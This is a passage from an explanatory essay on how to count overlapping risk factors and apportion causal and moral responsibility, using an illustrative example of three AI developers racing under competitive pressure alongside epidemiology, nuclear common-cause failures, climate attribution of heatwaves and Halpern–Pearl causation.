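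Critics can reasonably call such numbers guesses. Several of the academics Clare consulted objected that the 2022 model had no feedback loops and left out important actors such as rogue states. Clare accepted that it missed some dynamics and expected some of its probabilities to change by a factor of ten. Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no probabilities, argue that multiplying capability, autonomy and access would obscure how different the mechanisms are. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can check these models against outcomes, and that extra detail can make a poorly grounded model look more accurate than it is.

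The usual reply is that people who set priorities already rely on numbers, whether or not they write them down. A donor who pays for research on AI safety rather than diplomacy is acting as if the research reduces risk more per dollar. In the 80,000 Hours guide, Clare makes this kind of judgement explicit, guessing that reducing the chance of war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Preventing war would reduce five risks at once, but on that guess most people would still do better to work on a specific one. Anyone who thinks it is only three times harder can check whether the advice changes. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that numbers make predictions easier to test. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, people know to review the model, whereas a prediction that damage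 will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

This reply is right, but it proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Choosing between two projects implies that one is better, but not that either has a particular probability, and a wide range of figures could support the same choice. So the useful question is often whether the ranking holds despite the uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models for this reason. Models with different estimates of the total damage may still show the same measure reducing it most.

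The three-developer example shows how that can happen. Suppose protecting testing from competitive pressure costs a regulator the same as protecting containment, and it can afford only one. Protecting testing lowers the risk from a release made under pressure from 1% to 0.4%, while protecting containment lowers it to 0.5%. The two savings overlap, so we can't add them. Protecting testing lowers the risk more because pressure multiplies the failure rate of testing by 2.5 and that of containment by only 2. The regulator would make the same choice if serious flaws were a hundred times rarer, because it needs to know only which safeguard the pressure weakens more in proportion.

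## Counting factors that overlap

Suppose the regulator could afford to protect both safeguards from competitive pressure. The separate reductions in risk, 60% for testing and 50% for containment, add up to 110%, which is impossible. The illustrative numbers of the three-developer example show that protecting both cuts the risk by 80%:

| Safeguards restored | Calculation | Risk per release | Reduction |
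|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% × 50% × 20% | 1% | none |
| Testing | 10% × 20% × 20% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Containment | 10% × 50% × 10% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Both | 10% × 20% × 10% | 0.2% | 80% |

A thousand releases under pressure would bring ten catastrophes on average. If longer tests catch everything shorter ones do, and full containment holds wherever weak containment would, then two of the ten would happen even with both safeguards at full strength. Three require only the shorter tests, two require only the weaker containment, and three require both. Full testing would prevent six of the ten and full containment would prevent five, but restoring both would prevent eight rather than eleven, because both totals include the three joint cases.

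Epidemiologists have the same problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain it in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in every 100,000 develop the cancer each year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so 75% of the cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to drinking. These percentages add up to 142%, and such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model* repeats Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. The lamp goes out if any one of them is missing, so the system contains "500% causality".

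A cancer that needs both asbestos and tobacco belongs in the shares for both work and smoking, so the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Critics overlooked this after scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in the 1970s that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. They added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that these left too little for work. Similarly, in the three-developer example, poor engineering accounts for all of the average risk even though competitive pressure accounts for two-thirds of it, because every catastrophe needs a serious flaw and flawless engineering would prevent them all.

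If each factor multiplies the risk by the same amount regardless of the others, an analyst can still combine the shares by multiplying the fractions of the risk that remain after fixing each factor. Restoring testing leaves 40% of the risk and restoring containment leaves half of that, so 20% remains. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* combines several features of a poor diet this way, because summing their shares would overestimate their joint effect. The result can still be too high if the same people tend to have several of these eating habits.

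The shares attributed to separate factors can add up to more than their combined share even when the factors don't overlap. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Levin's formula gives 16.7% for the first exposure and 37.5% for the second, or 54.2% in total, although together they account for only about 44%. The formula overstates each share because it assumes that everyone without a given exposure is at the baseline risk, when some of them have the other exposure. Calculating each share from the risk in the whole population gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the combined share.

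### Wholly genetic and wholly dietary

In phenylketonuria, genes and diet overlap completely as causes. People with this inherited disorder can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein-rich food, so it builds up and damages the brain. The damage occurs only when both the genes and the diet are present, so removing either would prevent every case. Genes and diet therefore each account for 100% of cases.

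Phenylketonuria looks almost entirely genetic, as Pearce and Vandenbroucke explain in *Educational note* (2019). Nearly everyone eats phenylalanine, so genes account for virtually all the difference between people who develop the disease and people who don't. Yet doctors prevent it by changing the diet, because they can't change the genes. A factor that explains almost none of the variation can therefore be the best one to act on.

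Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers whose chickens get yellow legs only if they belong to a certain breed and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several breeds and would blame the genes, while the other, who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed, would blame the corn. Both have observed correctly, but neither has found what share of the yellowness comes from genes.

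Ord applied the same reasoning to existential risk, telling Wiblin and colleagues that risk factors "don't have to add to one" because they overlap. Each estimate assumes the other factors are still present. Guaranteed peace between the great powers might remove a tenth of the risk today, but it would remove less if AI were already safe, since part of the benefit of peace comes from handling AI better.

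### Splitting the overlap

Sometimes people need shares that add up to the total, for instance to divide the cost of repairs. The usual method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a team whose members make one another more productive. The analyst introduces the factors one at a time, notes how much each one raises the risk, and repeats this for every possible order. Each factor's share is its average increase across all the orders.

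In the three-developer example, pressure raises the risk from 0.2% to 1%, so there are 0.8 percentage points to divide. There are only two orders:

| Order in which the safeguards weaken | Points added by weaker testing | Points added by weaker containment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, then containment | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Containment, then testing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (the Shapley split) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

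In terms of the ten catastrophes, each safeguard gets the cases that needed it alone, plus half of the three that needed both.

This method is the only way of dividing the total that has all four properties listed in *Explaining the "Why"* (2026). The shares sum to the total, a factor that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and factors with identical effects get equal shares. Also, if a total is the sum of two parts, each factor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the parts.

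Averaging gives every order the same weight, as if neither safeguard were more likely to weaken first. Suppose companies always shorten their tests first and cut back on containment later. Using that order alone would give testing 0.3 points and containment 0.5, which reverses the ranking produced by averaging.

The split also depends on how the analyst divides the factors. Suppose weak containment consists of too few staff and poor equipment, and the failure rate rises only when a company has both problems. If the analyst lists them separately, testing gets 0.4 points and the two containment problems get 0.2 each. Testing's share falls by 0.05 points although nothing about the companies has changed.

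Each factor's share also depends on the baseline. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace an extreme event among AI agents to particular actions, measuring the risk against a safe baseline. The three-developer example uses the two failure rates without pressure as its baseline. If the baseline were instead perfect safeguards, with tests that never miss a flaw and containment that never fails, testing and containment would each get half of the entire 1%.

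### Whether there is anything to split

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks when there is a fact about how much each cause contributed to an effect. He starts with a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can calculate the force that each would exert alone, and the two add up to the actual force on the particle, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. When causes interact, that question may have no answer.

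Sober's argument builds on one the geneticist Richard Lewontin made in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to say how much each contributed to a single event.

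Geneticists tried to avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation in a population comes from genes. Lewontin replies that this is a different question and that its answer changes with the population, as it does for the two farmers. Holding one cause fixed can even increase the variation, for example if a farmer moves every plant to a soil where the varieties differ more.

Three of the ten catastrophes needed failures of both testing and containment, as a wall needs both mortar and bricks. No further evidence could show that testing contributed half or 70% to any of them. Shapley's method splits each of these cases equally between the two factors because it treats them alike and leaves no part unassigned. Lewontin would object to assigning every part, since that presupposes that a complete set of shares exists.

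Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, show how much a factor's share of responsibility depends on the rule used. In their data, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For someone with both exposures who develops the disease, dividing the joint cases equally assigns about 52% of the responsibility to smoking, 46% to asbestos and the rest to background causes. Under the other rules they try, smoking's share ranges from about 33% to 62%, and they leave open which rule people should choose. In the three-developer example, dividing the joint cases equally gives testing 45%, containment 35% and the background 20%, which matches the Shapley result.

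Shapley's rule is at least a natural choice. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that a method climate scientists had proposed for separating interacting factors is the Shapley value in another form. People who want a complete and even-handed split may well arrive at the same formula from different starting points. That makes it a good convention, but it doesn't answer Sober's objection, because wanting a complete split doesn't show that one exists in nature.

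An analyst can describe the overlap without dividing it between the factors. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns shares to combinations of causes, and these shares sum to 100%. For the ten catastrophes, the shares would be 30% for testing alone, 20% for containment alone, 30% for the two together and 20% for neither.

In *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?*, the philosophers Baron, Beebee and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody needs degrees of causation because we can refer directly to whichever feature of the world matters for the purpose. A regulator choosing a repair needs to know that restoring testing would save 0.6 points if containment stays weak, and 0.3 if someone has already restored containment. Neither repair would save 0.45 points, the Shapley figure.

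### When one condition weakens several safeguards

Overlap can also distort the estimate of total risk. Engineers often install two pumps where one would do. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. But the pumps may share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a basement that floods, so a common-cause failure can disable both.

The beta-factor model is the simplest correction. It assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group:

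Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Q is the probability that a given pump fails. It is the sum of (1 − β)Q, the probability that the pump fails from a cause of its own, and βQ, the probability that a shared cause disables both pumps. If Q is 1% and β is 10%, a shared cause disables both pumps one time in 1,000. Double failures are then about eleven times as frequent as they would be if the pumps failed independently.

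The beta factor model covers only two cases: one pump fails, or the whole group does. According to the NRC's handbook for analysing events at nuclear plants, operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models. The NRC's method uses records of past failures to estimate how often exactly two components fail together, how often exactly three do, and so on. The beta factor can still help where such records are scarce, as they are for AI.

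Competitive pressure needs a different calculation because it makes testing and containment each more likely to fail, rather than disabling both at once. If pressure is present half the time, testing misses 35% of serious flaws on average and containment fails 15% of the time. An analyst who treated the two as independent would multiply these averages and get 10% × 35% × 15% = 0.525%. The correct figure is 0.6%, halfway between the 0.2% without pressure and the 1% with it. The analyst's estimate is too low because short tests and weak containment occur in the same releases.

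To find the gap, we multiply the flaw rate by the share of releases with pressure, the share without it, and the amount by which pressure raises each failure rate:

10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 30% × 10% = 0.075%

Pressure that weakened the safeguards more would widen the gap. The top row of this table is the three-developer example, and the others change only the failure rates under pressure:

| Testing misses a flaw, under pressure | Containment fails, under pressure | Risk if treated as independent | Correct risk |
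|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.525% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

With two safeguards and pressure present half the time, the true chance that both fail is at most double the estimate that assumes they fail independently. A rare condition can cause a much larger error. Suppose two alarms each normally fail one time in 1,000 but fail half the time during a power cut, and the power is out 1% of the time. Multiplying their average failure rates gives a chance of about one in 28,000 that both fail, when the true figure is one in 400.

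Ord had doubts about "double catastrophes", in which two disasters strike together, pointing out that two events with a chance of one in 100 each would coincide only one time in 10,000 unless something made them correlated. A shared risk factor could make them correlated. For example, hostility between great powers might make both a war and an engineered pandemic more likely in the same decade.

### Double counting in a risk register

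A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists its risks, usually with a probability and a severity for each. The clearest sign of double counting is a factor listed beside the hazards it contributes to. A register for a release under pressure might list an uncontrolled AI system at 1%, competitive pressure at 0.8%, short tests at 0.6% and weak containment at 0.5%. Each figure is correct on its own, but the total is 2.9%, while the release's actual risk is 1%. Assigning a probability to each of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey and adding them up would create the same problem, because competition is one of the 24.

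Other signs of overlap are easier to miss. Two rows may describe the same decision under different names, such as "race dynamics" and "inadequate testing". The reductions in risk expected from several measures may also add up to more than the risk they are meant to reduce.

Analysts can also double-count by trying to be careful. The NRC's handbook reports that in some reactor models, analysts put the same emergency generator into several overlapping groups to avoid underestimating common-cause failures, and could overestimate them as a result. The handbook generally recommends putting each component in only one group. For sites with several reactors, some analysts also assumed that similar equipment in different reactors was as likely to fail together as equipment within one. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactors.

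Deleting the row for competitive pressure would correct the total, but it would also hide the pressure from readers of the register. A simple repair is to list hazards and factors separately. The risks from the hazards add up to the total risk, as long as each catastrophe appears under only one hazard. The list of factors shows how much removing each one would lower that total, without adding those amounts together.

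A single shared diagram, such as a Bayesian network, takes more work but gives the right total. Competitive pressure appears in the network only once, and the calculation yields 0.6% because it accounts for which failures occur under the same conditions.

For a planned series of measures, the analyst can remove the factors in a stated order and recalculate the risk after each step. Restoring testing first lowers the risk by 0.6 points, and restoring containment then lowers it by another 0.2. In the reverse order, containment lowers it by 0.5 and testing by 0.3. The total is 0.8 either way, but the analyst should use the order in which the measures will take effect. Otherwise, a regulator that has already secured full tests might pay for better containment expecting to lower the risk by 0.5 points per release, and lower it by only 0.2.

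## Judging after a catastrophe what the factor contributed

The regulator was deciding what to repair before the next release. After a catastrophe, an investigator wants to know whether competitive pressure caused that particular one, and a risk estimate doesn't settle this.

Courts and accident investigators usually start with the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 clearly meets this test, because MCAS would not have pushed the nose down if the sensor had worked. The test is much harder to apply to Boeing's rivalry with Airbus, because nobody knows what aircraft Boeing would have built without that rivalry.

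The test can also give the wrong answer when everyone agrees on the facts. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and the but-for test implies that Suzy didn't break it.

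### The probability that the factor was necessary

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the factor, so statisticians estimate a probability. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm occurred.

The three-developer example shows how to calculate it. With its illustrative numbers, a thousand releases under pressure bring ten catastrophes on average, and the same thousand without pressure would bring two. If pressure never prevents a catastrophe, those two are among the ten. The other eight needed the pressure, so the probability of necessity is 80%. In general, if R₁ is the risk with the factor and R₀ the risk without it,

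PN = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − R₀/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR

where RR is R₁ divided by R₀, or 5 in the example. The 80% applies to a catastrophe that happened under pressure. The population attributable fraction was lower, at two-thirds, because it also counted catastrophes from releases without pressure.

Like Levin's formula, this formula requires a fair comparison. If the companies under pressure also had weaker engineers, and their releases would carry a 0.4% risk even without the pressure, the right answer would be 60%. Comparing them with calmer companies, whose releases carry a 0.2% risk, would wrongly give 80%.

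The formula also assumes that the factor never prevents the harm. Pressure might occasionally do so, for instance by pushing a company to release a small system before it has finished a more dangerous one. If pressure would have prevented both of the catastrophes that happen in the calmer world, then none of the ten under pressure would have happened without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. Without the assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound, and the true figure lies between 80% and 100%.

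Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk, which makes the formula give 50% or more. *Epidemiological evidence in law* points out, in a comment on a South Korean ruling about smoking, that a smaller increase doesn't show that the factor probably wasn't the cause, because the formula gives a lower bound that may be well below the true probability. The result still depends heavily on the size of the effect. If pressure raised both failure rates by only 12%, as in the injury study, the formula would give 20%.

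The count of eight in ten also depends on the assumption that hidden facts already settle every case, so that a given flaw either would or would not have escaped the full tests. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study processes that stay random even when every relevant fact is fixed. If a release were such a process, running it again without pressure would carry a 0.2% chance of disaster, independent of the first outcome, and the probability of necessity would be 99.8%.

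We can infer little about the pressure from that figure. Catastrophes are so rare that, by the same reasoning, a factor that barely changed the risk would also score about 99%. For software, the hidden-facts view seems closer to the truth, at least in part, because the flaw is in the system before anyone tests it. If only the flaw were settled in advance and everything else were left to chance, the figure would be 98%.

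### Harm that would have come later

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, by Greenland and Robins (1988), explains why the usual figure can understate how often a factor played a part. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, but only 18 would have without the radiation. The usual figure is the excess as a share of all cases, which here is six out of 24, or 25%.

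The radiation may have given six men leukaemia they would never have had and left the other 18 cases unaffected. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years. Without the radiation, six of the men would then have fallen ill only after the study ended, so the excess would still be six cases, even though the radiation contributed to all 24. Even with a perfect comparison group, we would need to know how radiation causes leukaemia to distinguish these possibilities.

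A factor can cause every death in a group and still produce no excess deaths over a long enough period. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who caught rabies, which killed all its victims at the time. All of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so rabies caused no excess deaths over that period.

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) uses Rothman's pies to describe the same problem. A person who falls ill when one pie is complete may later complete another, in which case removing the first would only have delayed the illness. This happens more often when the pies share a slice. In one example, 16% of exposed people complete two pies that share a slice, compared with 6.4% for two pies that don't.

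Every catastrophic release has a serious flaw as one of its causes. Suppose pressure leads a company to release a flawed system in March, and without pressure it would have released the same system in September, with the flaw still undetected. The pressure was necessary for a catastrophe by June but not for one by December. A probability of necessity therefore means little unless the investigator states the period it covers. The delay itself may matter a great deal if six months would have been long enough for someone to find the flaw.

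### Heatwaves and the companies behind them

Climate scientists have taken this reasoning furthest. They call the same expression the fraction of attributable risk, which is one minus the ratio of an extreme event's probability without warming to its probability in the actual climate. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, recall an early proposal to use this fraction to set compensation. Under that proposal, if warming tripled the risk of a flood, those who contributed to the warming would together owe two-thirds of the damage.

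*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, by Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), is the largest application so far. They started with 226 heatwaves recorded in a disaster database between 2000 and 2023, and dropped 13, mostly because their statistical model fitted them badly. For each remaining heatwave, they averaged the temperature over the affected region and days, and did the same for other years. They combined weather records with climate models to work out how the odds of such heat change as the planet warms, then compared the odds in the actual climate with those in the climate of 1850–1900.

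Warming had made all 213 heatwaves more likely. The fractions in this table follow from their ratios:

| Heatwaves | How many times more likely | Fraction of attributable risk |
|---|---|---|
| India, May 2006 (smallest effect) | 1.22 | 18% |
| Median, 2000–2009 | about 20 | 95% |
| Median, 2010–2019 | about 200 | 99.5% |
| The 55 most affected | at least 10,000 | at least 99.99% |

The count of 55 is very uncertain, with a 95% range from 7 to 158. The most extreme heatwaves are rare, so there is little data on how rare they used to be, a difficulty that Scientific American also raised. The resulting uncertainty affects the fraction less than the ratio. Warming made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest more than 10,000 times as likely by the central estimate and only seven times as likely by the lower bound, but even the lower bound gives a fraction of 86%.

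Quilcaille and colleagues then traced part of the warming to 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, some of which are states. They counted the emissions from both making and burning a company's products, and used a simplified climate model to find how much cooler the world would have been without each producer's emissions. The 180 producers account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023. Each producer's emissions made between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Carbon Brief reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions did this for 51 heatwaves, although they made the heatwaves only 0.04°C hotter on average.

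A few hundredths of a degree can have this effect because some of the heatwaves were almost impossible in the preindustrial climate. If warming raises an event's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the event is 10,000 times more likely but still very unlikely. More importantly, the ratio describes what one producer's emissions would do if added to a preindustrial climate. The but-for test would instead remove that producer's emissions from today's climate and leave everyone else's in place. Removing the emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, would hardly have changed the chance of any heatwave, yet Quilcaille and colleagues credit it with making 16 of them possible.

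Callahan and Mankin do remove one company's emissions at a time. They avoid the fraction of attributable risk because the damage from a heatwave depends on how hot it gets, and often rises faster than the temperature. They ran a climate model with and without each company's emissions, calculated how the difference affected the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income. They repeated the last calculation 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty at every step.

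Heat due to 111 companies cost the world an estimated $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020 (90% range: $12 trillion to $49 trillion). Chevron's estimated share was $1.98 trillion ($0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion). Estimates for single heatwaves are less certain. Chevron's emissions cost Russia an estimated $2.8 billion during the 2010 heatwave, but the range runs from a loss of $7.7 billion to a gain of $1 billion. The evidence that Chevron caused losses over the thirty years is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused any in Russia that summer.

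These losses grow almost in proportion to emissions, unlike the chance of an extreme heatwave. Each extra percentage point of world emissions adds about $834 billion. The losses attributed to each of the five largest companies separately add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five companies' emissions together gives about $9 trillion. Overlap between contributors is therefore a small problem here, although it was a large one for testing and containment.

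The estimate depends more on other choices, such as the year when counting starts. For a company responsible for 5% of emissions, the loss is $4.2 trillion if counting starts in 1850 but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when scientists were reaching agreement about warming. Callahan and Mankin also assume that if Chevron had never existed, no other company would have replaced its sales. Other companies would presumably have sold some of the same oil, so the true difference would be smaller. They leave out the benefits of the energy, and their figures cover only extreme heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that victims of Hurricane Helene's floods could not readily use the method.

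Climate scientists disagree about how much such results show about responsibility. Karsten Haustein of the University of Leipzig told Scientific American that "we absolutely can allocate blame". But Yann Quilcaille told *Nature*, according to Gizmodo, that a scientist can't assign legal responsibility for the heatwaves. Quilcaille's view seems right, because the calculation measures a contribution to warming, not what a company knew or could have done.

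### What an AI investigator would have instead

Climate scientists can make these estimates because they have decades of temperature records for every region, including many hot summers, and a physical model they can check against observed warming. An investigator of an AI catastrophe would have neither. There may be only one event, and no established equation gives how long a company would have spent on testing if its rivals had been less threatening.

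Investigators of an AI catastrophe might have one advantage, because software can be tested again. If the company kept a copy of the system it released, investigators could put that copy through the full tests the company skipped, and learn something about the actual case as well as similar ones.

Of the ten catastrophes in the three-developer example, full tests would have prevented six. If testers find the flaw in the rerun, this catastrophe is one of those six, and the pressure was necessary for it. If they miss it, this catastrophe is one of the other four. Two of those depended on the weaker containment, and the other two would have happened even without the pressure, so the probability of necessity falls from 80% to 50%. This works only if the testers don't know what flaw they are looking for, because knowing would make it much easier to find.

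Investigators of a war have nothing similar, since they can't rerun July 1914 without the alliances.

### When no single contributor was necessary

Suppose investigators establish that competitive pressure was necessary for the catastrophe, and then ask who created the pressure. Assume that three developers were racing and that any two would have been enough to create it. If any one of them had held back, the pressure would still have existed. Because the pressure was overdetermined in this way, none of the three contributed to it by the but-for test, even though it came entirely from what they did.

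Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that can handle such cases, which Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews. The analyst first writes a structural model: a list of variables, with an equation showing how each depends on the others. For a forest fire, the variables might be lightning, an arsonist's match and the fire, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either source is enough to start a fire,

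fire = max(lightning, match)

and if the wood is so wet that it takes both,

fire = min(lightning, match)

To see what would have happened without the match, the analyst replaces the equation for the match with "match = 0" and solves the other equations again.

Suppose lightning strikes and a lit match falls, and either is enough to start a fire. Removing the match alone would not prevent the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore let the analyst change other variables before removing the match. Roughly, the match is a cause if the fire depends on it under some contingency, such as no lightning.

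Without a further condition, this would count too many things as causes, including Billy's throw. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy. Halpern and Pearl require the result to also hold when the analyst restores facts about what actually happened along the way. One such fact is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact restored, Billy's throw doesn't break the bottle even if Suzy doesn't throw, so it was not a cause.

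The analyst gets this answer only if the model records which rock hit first. In a cruder model, with just the two throws and the bottle, both children count as causes. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength, because it turns an argument about the word "cause" into one about which model describes the events better. It also means a company and its critics could apply the same definition to the same disaster and disagree, for example over whether the model should include a rival's release that came a week too late to matter.

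### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under this definition, each of the three developers is a cause of the pressure, because the pressure would depend on that developer if one of the other two held back. But the definition doesn't distinguish degrees of causation. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, every voter is a cause of the victory, just as each of the winner's supporters is when the vote is 6 to 5.

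Chockler and Halpern add a measure. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this contributor. At 6–5 a single switched vote would change the result, so N is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone who is not a cause scores 0.

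For the three racing developers, N is 1, because one would have to hold back before the pressure depended on either of the other two. Each developer therefore scores 1/2, for a total of 1.5. If only two had raced, each would have been essential and scored 1, for a total of 2. With ten racing, each would score 1/9. The scores measure how close each developer came to being decisive, so they can't be used to divide a bill. A Shapley split would give each of the three a third.

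An investigator who doesn't know whether the pressure was necessary for the catastrophe can calculate each developer's expected score. There is an 80% chance that the pressure was necessary, in which case each developer scores 1/2. If each scores 0 otherwise, the expected score is 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4.

The measure fits some intuitions about shared responsibility but not others. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites research showing that it matches the way people allocate responsibility, though only qualitatively. But it gives the same score of 1 to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, who might reasonably feel less responsible.

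The degree of responsibility also takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure for that, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should expect to bear given what they know before acting. They illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

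The developers' blame for the pressure depends in the same way on what they believed about their rivals. Suppose all three decide at the same moment. A developer that is certain both of the others will race has a degree of blame of 1/2. One that gives each rival an even chance of racing has a higher figure:

¼ × ½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 5/8

The three terms cover both rivals racing, exactly one racing, and neither racing, in which case there is no pressure. So a developer can lower its score by assuming that both rivals are racing. Chockler and Halpern allow for this kind of problem by letting the analyst use what someone should have known in place of what they did know. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning of its well-documented dangers. A developer that never asked whether its rivals would agree to slow down might be in a similar position. They don't present this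 as a theory of moral blame, which would also have to consider people's intentions and alternatives.

### Why people name the trigger

In the three-developer example, the flaw was necessary for all ten catastrophes and the pressure for eight, so the but-for test gives an investigator little reason to focus on the flaw rather than the pressure. Most people would probably focus on the flaw anyway. Halpern notes that judgements about causes depend on what people consider normal. Someone explaining a forest fire mentions the match and takes the oxygen for granted, although the fire needed both.

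In a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did.

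The effect doesn't require anyone to break a rule. In a 2015 study by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, participants were told about a player who wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. The player won in every version of the story. Participants were more willing to say that the coin caused the win when the dice had to beat 2, which they nearly always do, than when they had to beat 11, which they rarely do, even though the coin was equally necessary in both versions.

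Competitive pressure is like the easy roll of the dice. Everyone in the industry faces it, so it seems like part of the background, and people focus on the unusual flaw or the engineer who broke a rule. A deliberate act draws even more attention. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss a man who starts a small fire near a forest by dropping a lit cigarette. The fire is about to go out when someone else pours oil on it. They hold that only the second person caused the forest to burn. An investigator with the same instinct would blame a person who misused an AI system and give less attention to the haste that left it poorly protected.

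The experiments used short invented stories, and professional investigators have procedures meant to correct for such habits. The habit is also often useful. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that people pick out the abnormal condition because it is usually the best one to change. Removing oxygen, for example, is not a practical way to prevent forest fires. But people can sometimes change a normal condition, or at least make it less harmful, as with New York's emissions tests.

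An investigator can avoid the habit by choosing the comparison deliberately. Asking why this release failed when the company's last five did not will lead them to the flaw, because the pressure was there every time. They could find the pressure by asking why AI releases fail more often than new medicines do. This matters because if the company repairs only the flaw, releasing its next system under the same pressure still carries a 1% risk of catastrophe.

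## Dividing moral responsibility for a shared risk factor

Tracing a catastrophe to competitive pressure, and that pressure to three developers, is not enough to show that any of them is to blame. Sartorio points out in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that we don't blame people for the many things they cause but could not have foreseen.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out the usual conditions for blame. The person's act or omission must be one of the causes of the harm, and they must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson treats causation only as a threshold, and holds that how much responsibility someone bears depends on how far they could have acted otherwise.

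Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who gives staff strong reasons to hurry should expect safety to suffer, even without knowing which check they will skip. Responsibility also depends on a person's role. An oil executive's failures may contribute less to a disaster than the mistakes of workers on the rig, but Thompson would still count the executive's failures among the most important causes if they were a dereliction of duty.

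A causal share therefore can't serve as a share of blame. In the three-developer example, the Shapley split assigned more of the added risk to weak testing than to weak containment. That doesn't make the testers more blameworthy than the containment team, especially if a manager set the schedule for both.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose an engineer knows about a flaw but can't stop the release, while a manager could stop it but doesn't know about the flaw. The company has done something terrible, yet each of them has an excuse. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel and colleagues defined it more precisely as a situation in which we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the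 Problem of Many Hands*.

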